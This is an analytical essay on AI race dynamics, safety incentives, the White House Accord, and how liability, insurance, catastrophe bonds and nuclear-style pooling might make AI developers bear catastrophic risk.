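Armstrong and his co-authors do not separate the effect of the prize from the effect of ignoring rivals' losses. Gan separates them in a scenario where three labs start with AI that can automate machine-learning engineering and race toward AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab spends a fixed share of its computing power on making its models more capable, 5% on safety, and the rest on serving customers. A catastrophe at any lab destroys the value of all three.

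Delay makes the race safer because safety research continues during it. In the scenario, a year of this research reduces the danger at every later stage by almost two-thirds. Delay also prolongs exposure to existing models. If the labs learned nothing from safety research, slowing down would only add to the danger, so racing labs would not choose it and a common rule would not require it.

Gan measures danger by cumulative hazard, the sum of the monthly hazard rates. A hazard rate of 1% a month for a year adds up to 12%, which means about an 11% chance of catastrophe. Let V be the amount by which cumulative hazard would fall if every lab took one month longer. A racing lab accepts another month of delay only if

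V ≥ Nr + κ(N − 1)π.

N is the number of labs. The discount rate, r, is the share of its rewards' value that a lab loses by receiving them a month later, which Gan sets at 0.25%. κ (kappa) measures how strongly the market rewards a head start. Each month of lead multiplies a lab's odds against a rival by e^κ, where e is now the usual mathematical constant. With κ = 0.075, a year's lead multiplies the odds by about 2.5. π, which was the chance that a system is safe in Tan's formulas, is now the prize's share of the industry's total value, here one half.

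To see where the expression comes from, suppose that the prize is $3 trillion and that each lab would be worth $1 trillion without it. A lab level with its two rivals has a one-in-three chance of the prize, so its expected worth is $2 trillion. Arriving a month sooner raises its chance of winning by about 1.7 percentage points, which is worth $50 billion, or 2.5% of its expected worth. Receiving everything a month earlier is worth another 0.25%, so a month of delay costs the lab 2.75% in total.

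When one lab slows down alone, it reduces only the danger from its own research, which is a third of the total, so cumulative hazard falls by V/3. For that reduction to be worth 2.75% to the lab, V must be at least 8.25%.

The lab's restraint also protects its two rivals, but the lab doesn't count their benefit, so its φ is one-third even before we count anyone outside the industry. A smaller φ shortens the delay here, just as it shortens testing in the testing model.

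The 8.25% hurdle has three parts. Discounting contributes r, or 0.25%. Uncounted harm to other labs contributes (N − 1)r, or 0.5%. The contest for the prize contributes κ(N − 1)π, or 7.5%.

### Removing one cause at a time

Gan calculates what the labs would do if one or both causes of racing disappeared. The race lengths below follow from the paper's formulas.

| Case | Hurdle per month | Computing power spent on capability | Length of the race | Chance of catastrophe |
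|---|---|---|---|---|
| Racing, with both causes | 8.3% | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Contest only | 2.75% | 3.1% | 37 months | 33% |
| Uncounted harm only | 0.75% | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule, with neither | 0.25% | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

In the contest-only case, each lab competes for the prize but counts all the hazard from its own research. In the case with only uncounted harm, a lottery awards the prize, so speed doesn't help anyone win it. The common rule sets the same research share for all three labs, chosen to maximize their combined value.

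The contest alone adds 2.5 percentage points to the hurdle of 0.25%, uncounted harm alone adds 0.5, and the two together add 8. The combined effect is 5 points larger than the sum of the separate effects because a lab that counts only a third of the hazard needs three times as much safety to justify whatever it gives up by delaying, including a chance at the prize. Ignoring rivals' losses would matter much less if labs had little to gain from speed.

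The share of the danger that the contest causes therefore depends on whether the contest or the uncounted harm is removed first. Removing the contest first cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 12%, which is 91% of the improvement that the common rule achieves. Removing the uncounted harm first cuts the chance to 33%, and removing the contest afterwards supplies only 39% of the improvement. The average of the two shares is 65%.

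The separate effects are more useful for policy than the average. In this scenario, eliminating the contest alone would lower the chance of catastrophe by 63 percentage points, and making labs count one another's losses would lower it by 42, so the contest is the better target.

A common rule as strict as the one in the table would be very hard to impose, because it nearly stops capability research and makes the race last almost six years. The best rule that delays the finish by no more than a year would still leave a 47% chance of catastrophe.

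### How much rests on assumptions

These figures describe a scenario and do not estimate the actual danger. The 18 months and the 75% come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan assumed the discount rate, the size of the prize and the 50% research share.

Gan also chose the strength of the contest, κ, rather than measuring it, using the value that would make the labs spend 50% of their computing power on capability. The contest therefore accounts for whatever discounting and uncounted harm don't explain. If labs discounted the future at 12% a year instead of 3%, the contest would need to account for only 5.25 points of the hurdle instead of 7.5.

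The assumed level of danger matters even more. If racing carried a 25% chance of catastrophe, a month of delay would prevent less harm, and a hurdle of 1.7% would be enough to explain the same speed. Discounting and uncounted harm account for 0.75 percentage points of that hurdle. Removing the contest first would achieve 69% of the common rule's improvement and removing it second would achieve 20%, for an average of 44%. The claim that the contest matters more than uncounted harm therefore depends on assuming that the race is very dangerous.

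The labs in Gan's model also ignore the effects on everyone else. Suppose the three labs are worth $6 trillion together and one more month of delay under their common rule would cut cumulative hazard by 0.2%. The month would save the labs about $12 billion in expected losses but cost them $15 billion through discounting, so they would not wait. If a catastrophe would cost the rest of the world $1,000 trillion, the same month would save other people nearly $2 trillion in expected losses. The public would also wait longer for the benefits of AI, which is a reason against delay, but the labs' best rule leaves out both effects.

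### Larger prizes and more rivals

Result 2, that a larger prize or more rivals lead to earlier launches and lower quality, holds strongly in Gan's scenario. Each row below shows the race with one thing changed.

| Change | Computing power spent on capability | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 75% |
| Prize is a quarter of industry value | 8.4% | 49% |
| Prize is three-quarters of industry value | 95% | 81% |
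| Two labs | 11% | 53% |
| Four labs | 95% | 81% |

The 95% figures are the maximum because every lab reserves 5% for safety. When another rival joins, each lab contributes a smaller share of the total hazard and has one more competitor to take the prize from.

In these rows, a new lab divides a fixed amount of danger into smaller shares. If each new lab instead adds its own danger, a lab may spend less on capability as rivals enter, because its chance of winning shrinks. In Gan's calculations, the total risk still rises as the number of labs grows from one to five.

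Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, reach a similar conclusion from different assumptions. In their model, firms divide limited resources between speed and safety. When the same total resources are spread over more firms, a larger share goes to speed, and the winning AI is more likely to cause a catastrophe.

They also find that a firm can expect to gain from achieving AGI only if the number of firms is below a critical level. Above that level, the expected value is negative, but firms race anyway, much as in Tan's suicide region. The new finding is that the number of competitors can push an industry into this position. Firms "may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins", Dziuda says in an article from the University of Chicago's Harris School of Public Policy (2026).

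### When more resources make a race safer

In the model of Bueno de Mesquita and his co-authors, giving every firm more resources always brings AGI sooner. It also makes AGI safer if the number of firms is below a critical level, and more dangerous if it is above. Dziuda attributes the gain in safety to firms having room to pursue both safety and capability when they have more resources.

A simplified race shows why the effect can reverse. Suppose winning safely is worth 100, and every firm loses 100 if there is a catastrophe. The winner's chance of causing a catastrophe equals the share of its resources it spent on speed. Firms discount the future at 10% a year. A firm that spent everything on speed would need ten years on average to succeed, or one year if it had ten times the resources.

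| Firms | Average value of AGI to each firm | Chance of catastrophe | Chance with ten times the resources |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | +14 | 23.9% | 21.4% |
| 3 | 0 | 25.0% | 25.0% |
| 5 | −12 | 26.7% | 28.2% |

The second column is what AGI is worth to a firm before anyone knows who will win. It uses the original level of resources.

A firm deciding whether to put more into speed compares winning now with what it can expect if the race continues. When two firms compete, both can expect to gain from continuing, and extra resources increase that expected gain by bringing the reward closer. Each firm then has less reason to hurry, so it puts a larger share of its resources into safety. With five firms, each will probably lose if the race continues, and extra resources bring that loss closer. This makes waiting less attractive, so each firm takes more risk to win immediately.

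With three firms, the two sides balance. The critical number of firms in a real industry would depend on the size of the prize, the harm to the firms and how well safety spending works, so readers can't take it from this table.

The danger of a race also depends on the technology. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, study how the price of computing power affects safety when two identical developers race. Cheaper computing makes the race safer if safety improves faster than performance as spending grows, after allowing for the fact that more capable systems are harder to control. If control becomes hard enough, cheaper computing makes the race more dangerous.

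Jensen and his co-authors also find that a very large subsidy to one developer could make a disaster as unlikely as the government wished, because the developer would be so far ahead that it could spend heavily on safety without fear of losing. A smaller subsidy could do harm by narrowing the gap between two developers. Armstrong and colleagues similarly find that a leader skimps on safety when the runner-up is close.

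Taxing or capping computing power could therefore help in one market and backfire in another. Dziuda suggests limiting the number of competitors first and then supporting those that remain. But that would give a few companies great power, and their customers would lose some of the benefits of competition.

### Why labs race faster when they are safer

The labs in Gan's model always spend 5% of their computing power on safety. If a regulator made all of them spend more, they would move faster, which would undo part of the improvement in safety.

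| Required safety share | Computing power spent on capability | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 50% | 75% |
| 10% | 58.9% | 67.5% |
| 25% | 75% | 53.6% |

When systems are safer, a month of delay prevents less harm, but the lab still loses just as much of its chance at the prize, so a delay that was barely worthwhile before no longer is. By the paper's formulas, requiring labs to spend 25% on safety would have lowered the chance of catastrophe to about 46% if they had kept spending 50% on capability. Instead they spend more on capability, and the faster race cancels roughly a quarter of that improvement.

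The labs in the last row have no computing power left for customers. They can afford this because Gan leaves out income during the race. A real company needs that income to pay for its computers, so it probably couldn't speed up as much.

Even with this offsetting, the requirement lowers the chance of catastrophe by 21 percentage points, which makes it well worth having. A common rule on speed lowers the chance far more, to 4.1% with the same 25% for safety.

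More productive safety research has a similar effect. If it produced knowledge 25% faster and the labs kept their original speed, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 63%. But the labs would respond by raising their spending on capability to 61%, which would bring the chance back up to 66%.

This goes beyond result 2. A larger prize lowers quality directly and also gives developers a reason to give up part of any safety improvement to move faster.

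### Publishing every finding

Gan finds one way to slow the race without limiting anyone's research. If every lab published all its findings about capability at once, the labs would slow to the pace of the common rule.

If each lab's research advanced a single shared technology, and whatever a lab discovered helped its rivals just as much, no lab could get ahead. A lab deciding whether to speed up would then weigh the whole increase in hazard against the whole benefit of arriving sooner, as the industry would.

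This need not conflict with the finding by Armstrong and his co-authors that information increases danger, because their teams learn how capable their rivals are without becoming more capable themselves. Learning that a rival is close behind encourages a leader to cut corners, but sharing all of the leader's knowledge with that rival removes the lead.

Real publication falls well short of this ideal. A lab could keep a three-month lead by publishing three months late, or it could keep its best ideas private. Foreign rivals could use the published findings without publishing their own. Publication might also help criminals, a danger Gan's model leaves out. The result helps explain what causes racing, but it doesn't justify releasing every dangerous model.

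### One lab slowing down alone

At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis whether he would support a pause if all his competitors paused too. "I think so," he answered. Fudenberg and Koh quote this exchange and Dario Amodei's reply that he would prefer such a pause but that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to reach.

Gan's scenario shows why a lab might hesitate to cut back first. If one lab cut its capability research to the level of the common rule, its two rivals would reduce theirs only from 50% to 35%. The chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 57%, about 27% of the reduction from binding all three labs to the rule. By the paper's formulas, the lab's own chance of winning the prize would drop from 33% to about 1%.

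Cutting the chance of catastrophe by 18 percentage points would still benefit the world enormously. But a lab would have to give up almost the whole prize to do it, so a profit-seeking company would not.

Bueno de Mesquita and his co-authors are more hopeful about unilateral commitments. In their model, a firm that convincingly commits to moving slowly can lead its rivals to slow down too, and all of them can end up better off. In Gan's model, rivals respond to a small act of restraint by slowing down if the prize is large compared with what each lab would be worth without it, and by speeding up if the prize is small. With Gan's baseline figures, they hardly respond.

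In both models, companies have a selfish reason to ask for regulation, because a rule that binds everyone protects each company from disaster without making it lose its place in the race. A company may therefore sincerely want a common rule but refuse to slow down alone, so its refusal isn't good evidence that its warnings are insincere.

### The White House Accord

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump published on September 29, 2026, is a recent test case. *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) lists the signatories as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia. "Super intelligence" is the president's preferred name for AI in general.

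Each company agrees to monitor its models for dangerous abilities and misalignment, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, hire an independent outside auditor, and set up an independent board committee to oversee the results. The accord is voluntary and has no penalties. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) reports that the companies have until December 31 to hire their auditors, and that the deadlines for control standards and board reviews are in January.

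The accord places no limit on speed, so in Gan's model the hurdle stays at 8.3% a month and the labs race as before. The audits could still reduce risk if they led companies to do more safety work. But in the model, even a fivefold increase in safety spending leaves the chance of catastrophe above 50%. Turning the accord into law would make the audits compulsory without changing the incentive to race.

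This may be too pessimistic about audits, because Gan does not model what an auditor might discover. A company that postponed a release after a bad audit would be slowing down, as OpenAI did when it held back GPT-6.1 Astra. But under a voluntary accord, that company would fall behind its rivals. In Gan's scenario, it would lose about 2.75% of its expected value for each month of delay.

If every company had to wait equally long for its audit, none would lose its place, and a month's wait would cost each only 0.25%. A mandatory waiting period could thus turn the accord's audits into a common rule on speed.

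## Losses that insurers will not cover

Insurance can also make a developer pay for risk in advance, through a premium, instead of facing a rare loss later. An insurer that can observe precautions may charge less to developers that test more, or refuse to cover those that test too little. Even a developer too poor to pay for a disaster would then have a financial reason to prevent one.

### When a premium restores care and when it removes it

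The developer in the capped testing model has $2.5 billion to lose, and its system might do $10 billion of harm. Without insurance it tests for 9.2 months, while society would prefer 23.0. Suppose it buys a policy that covers the full $10 billion, at a premium equal to the expected loss.

| Policy | Months of testing | Premium that covers the insurer's expected payments | Expected harm at launch |
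|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9.2 | None | $4 billion |
| Premium falls as testing goes on | 23.0 | $1 billion | $1 billion |
| Flat premium | 0 | $10 billion | $10 billion |
| Flat premium, developer pays the first $1.5 billion | 4.1 | $5.7 billion | $6.7 billion |

If the premium falls with every month of testing, each month saves the developer exactly what it saves society, so the developer tests for 23.0 months. With a flat premium, the developer saves nothing by testing and launches at once. Economists call this tendency to take less care when somebody else will pay for the loss *moral hazard*. An insurer that charged a flat $1 billion because it expected 23 months of testing would lose $9 billion on average.

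Real insurers observe some precautions and miss others. Suppose the premium falls by only 25 cents for every dollar that testing removes from the expected loss. The developer then tests for 9.2 months, the same as without insurance. Insurance makes this developer more careful only if the premium falls by more than 25 cents per dollar, because without insurance it already expected to pay for a quarter of the harm. A developer that could pay the whole $10 billion, and expected a court to make it do so, would become less careful with insurance unless the premium fell by the full dollar.

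The poorer developer also has no reason to buy the accurately priced policy. It would spend $3.3 billion on testing and the premium, whereas it expects to spend about $1.9 billion on testing and damages if uninsured. Trout argues that a judgment-proof company will not pay to insure debts it can escape, so the law has to require the insurance. He cites Judson Boomhower's 2019 study of oil and gas producers as evidence that a requirement can work. After Texas made producers obtain financial cover for environmental damage, some small producers with poor records left the industry and environmental outcomes improved.

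Insurers can limit moral hazard by leaving part of the loss with the policyholder, inspecting its work, making safety practices a condition of cover, and refusing claims after gross negligence. American car insurers go further and jointly fund an institute that rates how well vehicles protect people in crashes. But Trout also describes critics' examples of insurers that underpriced risk to win customers, or encouraged them to comply superficially and hide information. Whether insurance reduces harm overall depends on which behavior prevails, and the existence of a policy is little evidence of that.

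### What makes a risk insurable

Baruch Berliner set out the standard tests of insurability in 1982. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) lists eight of them, and an AI catastrophe does badly on most.

| Criterion | What an insurer needs | AI catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Randomness | Losses that happen by chance | Partly met: accidents qualify, deliberate attacks may not |
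| Maximum possible loss | A worst case the insurer can survive | Not met unless the policy limits payment |
| Average loss per event | A moderate loss it can estimate | Not met: there are no past catastrophes to average |
| Loss exposure | Enough losses to learn from | Not met: catastrophes are rare and leading developers few |
| Information | Knowledge close to the policyholder's | Weak: developers know far more about their models |
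| Premium | A price both sides can accept | Doubtful for large amounts |
| Cover limits | A limit that still leaves useful cover | Possible, but most of the harm stays uninsured |
| Public policy | Cover that does not reward wrongdoing | Met for honest accidents |

The problem of maximum loss is the easiest to solve in theory, because an insurer can cap what it pays. An insurer that promises at most $1 billion can survive a $1 trillion disaster, as long as it has not made the same promise to too many other customers. The cap lets insurers cover part of a catastrophe they could not insure in full, but the other $999 billion still falls on whoever would have borne it without the policy.

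Leung and colleagues condense the tests of insurability into six, one of which is that losses must be independent of one another. For example, an insurer with 1,000 policies, each with a 1% chance a year of a $10 million claim, expects to pay $100 million a year. If the claims are independent, $200 million in premiums and capital is enough in all but about one year in 500. If all 1,000 customers use the same AI model and one flaw causes every claim, the insurer still pays an average of $100 million a year, but it pays nothing in 99 years out of 100 and $10 billion in the other, so it needs $10 billion available every year. If capital costs 5% a year, each customer's premium rises from about $105,000 to $571,000, not counting the insurer's staff costs.

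The actual market is close to the second case. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) reports that three model providers account for more than 80% of deployments. Leung and colleagues consider this concentration the one truly new problem in AI insurance. Insurers have long experience of fraud and faulty software, but a failure at one model provider could produce claims from customers in many industries at once. Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon has called this "a systemic, correlated, aggregated risk".

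Estimating the probability may be harder still. Insurers usually start by offering a little cover, then expand it as claims records improve their estimates. Trout and colleagues point out that the length of tasks AI agents can complete alone is doubling about every four months. By the end of a one-year policy, insured agents could be doing tasks eight times as long as at the start, and claims from earlier agents would be of little use in predicting theirs. Trout and colleagues propose using performance tests instead of claims records. This seems sensible for common errors, which testers can count, but it is much weaker for a disaster that has never occurred. The premium for $20 billion of cover against such a disaster would be $200 million if its annual chance were 1% and $2 million if it were one in 10,000.

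### AI insurance in 2026

Most insurance that covers AI today does so unintentionally, through ordinary policies against computer intrusions, professional mistakes and injuries to the public. Insurers wrote many of these policies without thinking about AI, and the industry calls this *silent cover*. In December 2025 Trout found that brokers expected existing policies to pay for most of the AI failures seen so far, such as invented answers and copyright violations. Courts also tend to read ambiguous policy wording in the customer's favor.

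Trout considers it all but certain that existing policies already exclude some catastrophes, including warlike acts, nuclear or radiological harm, and failures of critical infrastructure. They also limit what the insurer pays for any single error. If a company has a limit of $5 million per claim and one data breach leads to 50 lawsuits, the insurer pays at most $5 million in total.

Insurers are now removing some of the silent cover. Verisk, which writes standard wording for American insurers, offers three clauses that exclude generative AI. The broadest removes cover for bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury from a company's general liability policy (Jergler, 2026, *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent*). The second removes cover only for personal and advertising injury, and the third removes it for injury and damage from products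 and completed work. Alana McMullin, a lawyer who handles insurance disputes, told Jergler in July that more insurers were asking state regulators for permission to use the clauses, but that nobody yet knew how widely insurers would use them.

The broadest clause matters most for outsiders, because general liability insurance normally pays when a business injures a passerby. A company that loses this cover has to pay for such injuries itself. This gives a company with enough money a reason to question its AI supplier more closely, which helps quality. But when the company can't pay, its victims no longer have an insurer to compensate them.

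Other insurers sell policies that explicitly cover AI risks. Munich Re has insured customers against declining model performance since 2018, and Armilla launched a liability policy backed by insurers at Lloyd's, the London insurance market, in April 2025. Leung and colleagues compared 55 kinds of AI threat with 26 insurance products and exclusions, and found that insurers focus on different risks, including invented answers, intellectual property and deepfakes. They classified the products mainly from public descriptions, and warn that the contracts may cover less.

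Trout and colleagues think companies could buy billions of dollars of explicit AI cover by 2030 if insurers share incident data and agree on standards. Several of them, including Trout, work in insurance and stand to gain if this market grows. But for now they advise insurers to exclude losses from failures at upstream model providers. The market would therefore start by covering the separate mistakes of individual businesses and leave out the kind of failure most likely to hurt everybody at once.

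*The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (Allen, 2026) proposes four government interventions to build a robust American market for AI insurance, so that insurance can speed up adoption. Whether faster adoption is good depends on how premiums are set. If they reflect risk, careful companies can proceed with confidence. Cheap cover for everyone would also subsidize careless companies.

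### What Anthropic told investors

On October 26, before selling shares to the public, the AI developer Anthropic filed a registration statement, *Form S-1* (2026). In it, the company warns that one insurer, or even the whole industry, may lack the capacity or expertise to cover the harm from a catastrophic incident, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (2026). It also tells investors that its current policies "may not provide sufficient coverage", as quoted in Zeballos-Roig's *Anthropic warns its insurance may not cover a 'catastrophic AI-related incident'* (2026).

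Companies list every risk they can think of in such filings, partly to protect themselves from shareholders' lawsuits, so the warning doesn't imply that Anthropic has calculated the size of a likely disaster. But Anthropic has no commercial reason to exaggerate the gap in its insurance, and its account agrees with Trout's.

Sellers (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*, reports that insurance did not fully pay for Anthropic's $1.5 billion copyright settlement, a much smaller loss than such a disaster could cause. Some of Anthropic's indemnities, or promises to cover other parties' losses, also have no upper limit. The prospect of paying an uninsured loss of this size still makes a rich company careful. EconoTimes reports that Anthropic says it may delay or withhold a model that needs more testing, and warns that doing so could hurt its competitive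 position. Insurance would offset the pressure not to delay only if the delay lowered the premium by enough.

### What $20 billion of cover would change

Trout estimates that a single company can buy at most about $20 billion of insurance by combining several policies. Insurers have promised far more in total, but they count on most customers not claiming at the same time. American property and casualty insurers together hold about $1.1 trillion in surplus, which also backs their policies on the country's houses, cars and factories.

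He then asks whether a $20 billion debt would bankrupt the leading developers. In 2025 he answered no for companies such as Google and Microsoft, and probably yes for most of the startups, though he said Anthropic, which investors then valued at about $60 billion, might be able to raise more money. The answer for Anthropic has since changed. By Mowshowitz's count, it has $131 billion on hand, more than six times the debt, although it has also committed roughly $800 billion to computing.

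What compulsory insurance could achieve depends heavily on how much the developer has to lose. Suppose the possible harm is $1 trillion and the law requires $20 billion of cover, with a premium that accurately follows the risk. A developer with $2.5 billion to lose would test for 31.1 months instead of 9.2, but the best duration for society would be 69.1 months. A developer with $1 trillion to lose and full liability would already test for 69.1 months, so the same policy would add nothing. With a flat premium, that developer would test for about six days less.

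Trout agrees that insurance would do little about judgment-proofness at the richest companies, but he would insure them for three other reasons. Safety research is expensive, and rivals benefit from it without paying. An accident at one developer would damage the reputation of all of them, as the 1979 Three Mile Island accident did for nuclear power companies. He also thinks founders in a young industry are prone to overconfidence. This may be the strongest of the three reasons. In the testing model, a developer that could pay for a $10 billion disaster but thought it one-tenth as likely as it was would not test at all. An insurer with a more accurate estimate could charge the developer enough to make 23.0 months of testing worthwhile.

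The insurer might be overconfident too. When several insurers compete for a customer and none knows the true risk, the one that underestimates it most is likely to offer the lowest price. Trout therefore wants a single specialized insurer, preferably a *mutual* (one owned by its policyholders). It would cover a few major developers for catastrophes and leave routine accidents to the ordinary market. He prefers this to a broad insurance requirement with shallow cover.

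His proposal would also ban *pure captives*, insurers owned by the only company they insure. A developer that paid premiums to its own captive would only be moving money between its accounts, and nobody outside the company would check its work.

He thinks the arrangement works best if the law makes developers pay without proof of fault, or makes one party exclusively liable. A rule that ignores fault leaves less for lawyers to dispute, so an insurer gains less by helping its customer hide evidence. Exclusive liability would have protected DuPont from the implant lawsuits. But it would be a poor rule for AI if the liable developer could not control what its customers did with the model.

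### Mutuals, catastrophe bonds and government support

Trout and colleagues address the same problem for the largest risks, including weapons of mass destruction, the collapse of critical infrastructure, and AI systems that escape human control. Their proposals include a mutual insurer for leading developers, catastrophe bonds, special liability rules and government support.

A mutual of five developers would have too few members to spread risk the way a car insurer does. If they shared a $20 billion loss equally, each would pay $4 billion, including the one that caused it. A developer able to pay the full amount itself would then bear only a fifth of the harm, which would weaken its incentive to be careful. In the model, it would stop testing 16.1 months earlier. But the other four would together risk $16 billion on its conduct, and they could charge it more if it were careless. As with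 Friedman's plan, this works only if rivals let one another inspect their AI models.

*Catastrophe bonds* bring in money from outside the insurance industry. Investors deposit, say, $1 billion and receive high interest. If a specified disaster occurs before the bond matures, the deposit pays for the damage. Otherwise, investors get it back. They already buy such bonds for hurricanes and earthquakes, partly because those disasters have little to do with the stock market. An AI catastrophe could make technology shares crash the same day, so investors would probably demand much higher interest. The parties would also have to agree in advance on what counts as an AI disaster.

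A catastrophe bond differs from Tan's bond, which a developer forfeits if it deploys a system without a safety certificate. Investors rather than the developer lose the money in a catastrophe bond, so selling one can create moral hazard, just as a flat insurance premium does.

After the attacks of September 11, 2001, insurers stopped covering terrorism, which delayed construction and grounded aircraft until governments intervened. Trout and colleagues warn that an AI disaster with about $100 billion in direct damage could cost several trillion dollars in lost output if it set off a slowdown and a similar withdrawal of insurance. A government can prevent that withdrawal by promising help in advance. But if it charges nothing for the promise, developers will count on taxpayers to bear the largest losses and will have less reason to avoid them.

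### How nuclear power pays for accidents

American nuclear power has combined several of these arrangements since 1957. Private insurers would then cover only $60 million per plant, and electricity companies would not build reactors while facing unlimited liability beyond that. In the Price-Anderson Act, Congress added $500 million of public money and capped total liability for an accident at $560 million. It later replaced the public money for large reactors with payments from their owners. In 2024 it extended the Act through 2065.

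| Layer | Who pays | Current amount |
|---|---|---|
| First | Private insurers, in return for premiums from the plant | $500 million per site |
| Second | Owners of all of the roughly 95 large reactors, after an accident | Up to about $166 million per reactor, or nearly $16 billion in all |
| Above the cap | No company; Congress has undertaken to consider further help | No fixed amount |

The first two layers total a little over $16 billion, close to Trout's estimate of the most a company can insure. Owners pay the second layer in installments of about $25 million a year per reactor, so victims could wait more than six years for the full amount. The money comes from these layers no matter who is legally responsible for the accident, so a supplier of pumps does not need its own nuclear policy.

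The Act keeps an owner's liability small. The company that causes an accident owes the same $166 million per reactor as every other owner. For a company with one reactor, that is about 1% of the harm if the damage is $16 billion, and less than 0.2% if it is $100 billion. Friedman's plan for AI is much stricter, because the company at fault would have to lose everything before its rivals paid.

A careless owner still risks losing its plant in an accident. The damaged reactor at Three Mile Island had been in commercial service for only three months, and cleaning it up cost about $1 billion. Claims and legal costs from people outside the plant came to about $71 million, all within the first layer. The second layer has never paid out. An AI developer has no reactor to lose and could often withdraw a faulty model and sell the next one, so a law copied from the Act might give it a weaker incentive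 to be careful than a nuclear operator has.

Jeffrey Dubin and Geoffrey Rothwell estimated in 1990 that capping liability for nuclear accidents subsidized each reactor by about $22 million a year. Anthony Heyes and Catherine Liston-Heyes revised this to about $2.3 million in 1998, and the Congressional Budget Office estimated about $600,000 in 2008. The highest figure is more than thirty times the lowest, mostly because there have been too few accidents to reliably estimate the chance of a very large one. Insurers of AI would have to estimate the chance of a very large loss with no comparable operating history.

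The main argument that the Act made reactors safer is that owners came to depend on one another. After Three Mile Island, they founded an institute to inspect one another's plants and a mutual to insure their own property, with premiums that reflect the inspectors' ratings. Plants had far fewer emergency shutdowns by the 1990s. But the federal regulator also tightened its rules in those years, and owners earned more when their plants ran without interruption, so it is hard to give insurance much of the credit. The liability cap gives nobody a reason to be careful. I think the Act probably subsidized risk a little, while the inspections and the mutual reduced it by more.

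Japan set no limit on the liability of nuclear plant owners, but the state still had to step in after the Fukushima accident in 2011. The plant's owner had only ¥120 billion of insurance, about $1.5 billion at the time. In 2016 the government estimated the total cost, including work on the plant itself, at ¥21.5 trillion, or nearly $190 billion. The government kept the owner in business so that the company could go on paying compensation.

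A $16 billion pool for AI, split equally among five developers, would require $3.2 billion from each, which the richest could easily afford. But nuclear insurance has always worked alongside a regulator that must license a reactor before it runs and keeps inspectors at the plant. An AI pool without licensing would copy how the nuclear industry pays for accidents but leave out much of what prevents them.

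### When no insurer is left to pay

A $200 billion disaster is too large for today's insurance market, but the economy could survive it and somebody could pay the victims. A bigger market, pooled payments and government support can all help with losses of this kind. Beyond some larger size, a disaster would bankrupt the insurers too, or destroy the courts, banks and governments that any payment depends on. More capital would not help then, and if everyone died there would be nobody to compensate.

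A charge can still affect behavior before such a disaster. Trout suggests that a government could collect premiums for risks that no private company can insure, including existential ones, and spend the money on safety. He acknowledges that this would be a tax on risk. Developers would pay it before any harm occurred, so it would not depend on what anyone could collect afterwards.

In the testing model, an accurate tax would lead a developer to test for as long as society wanted, however large the harm. If extinction were valued at $80,000 trillion, the developer would test for 182 months, until the chance that the defect remained was about one in 80 million, and the tax would then be only $1 billion. If the developer launched after 23 months, when that chance was still 10%, the tax would be $8,000 trillion, which would amount to a ban.

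The tax would be hard to set. A one-in-a-million chance of extinction would call for a tax of $80 billion, and a one-in-ten-million chance for $8 billion. The developer and the government could not distinguish those two risks with any claims record or safety test available today, so any figure they argued over would be a guess. Trout hopes that efforts to prevent smaller catastrophes will also reduce the existential risk, to the extent that the two are correlated. Insurers could then help reduce that risk by pricing the disasters they can survive, but their premiums would give developers no reason to prevent failures that occur only in the largest disasters.

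## Defects that cannot be found before launch or repaired after it

Liability, insurance premiums and taxes can give a developer a reason to look for defects, but more testing does not help if no available test can find them. Permanent harm is a separate problem, because lost customers, recalls and repairs cannot undo it. Either problem can undermine result 4, that launching early and repairing later can be best.

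### Why software companies sell first and fix later

*Sell First, Fix Later* (Arora, Caulkins and Telang, 2003) studies a software company that can launch a program with bugs and pay to fix them later. A patch costs about the same however many people use the program, because each extra copy of the patch costs almost nothing. A $1 million patch costs $100 per user with 10,000 users, but only 10 cents per user with 10 million. A software company with a large market therefore has a strong reason to launch early and patch later, whereas a carmaker has to pay a mechanic for every car it recalls.

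A company that invests more in patching can also launch sooner. When two companies compete, the one with the more valuable product launches earlier than a monopolist would, and with more bugs. That company's customers still get more value, because they can use the product sooner and receive better support.

The 2006 version of *Sell First, Fix Later* reports that a monopolist launches later, and with fewer bugs, than would be best for society. This is presumably because it also sells fewer copies than would be best, which leaves fewer users over whom to spread the cost of a patch. Although a developer in the testing model never tests for too long, commercial software companies may sometimes do so, and a rule that delayed every release could therefore do harm.

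Selling first and patching later works well only if somebody notices the bug before it does much damage and the patch reaches the people who need it. *The Attack of the Clones* examined how 8.4 million computers received patches for 1,593 security flaws in ten popular Windows programs. A computer can hold several copies of the same faulty code, so an owner may patch one, think the problem is fixed and remain exposed through another.

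AI that runs on the developer's own servers avoids this difficulty, because the developer can replace the model for every customer at once. *Patching the Cloud* adds that a company that runs its software for its customers bears more of the cost of defects than one whose customers run it themselves. Result 4 should therefore hold well for everyday defects in hosted AI.

### What a month of testing can save

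Suppose a new AI system has a 2% chance of containing a serious flaw. A month of testing finds a quarter of such flaws, so it has a 0.5% chance of finding one in this system. The delay costs $100 million.

| | First failure costs $1 billion, then the developer repairs the flaw | First failure costs $1 trillion |
|---|---|---|
| Expected harm without the test | $20 million | $20 billion |
| Saved by a test that finds a quarter of such flaws | $5 million | $5 billion |
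| Saved by a test that cannot find the flaw | Nothing | Nothing |

For a developer that bears all of the harm, a month of testing breaks even when the first failure would cost $20 billion. If that failure would cost only $1 billion, the developer should skip the test, launch, and repair the flaw if it appears. At $1 trillion, the test saves fifty times what it costs.

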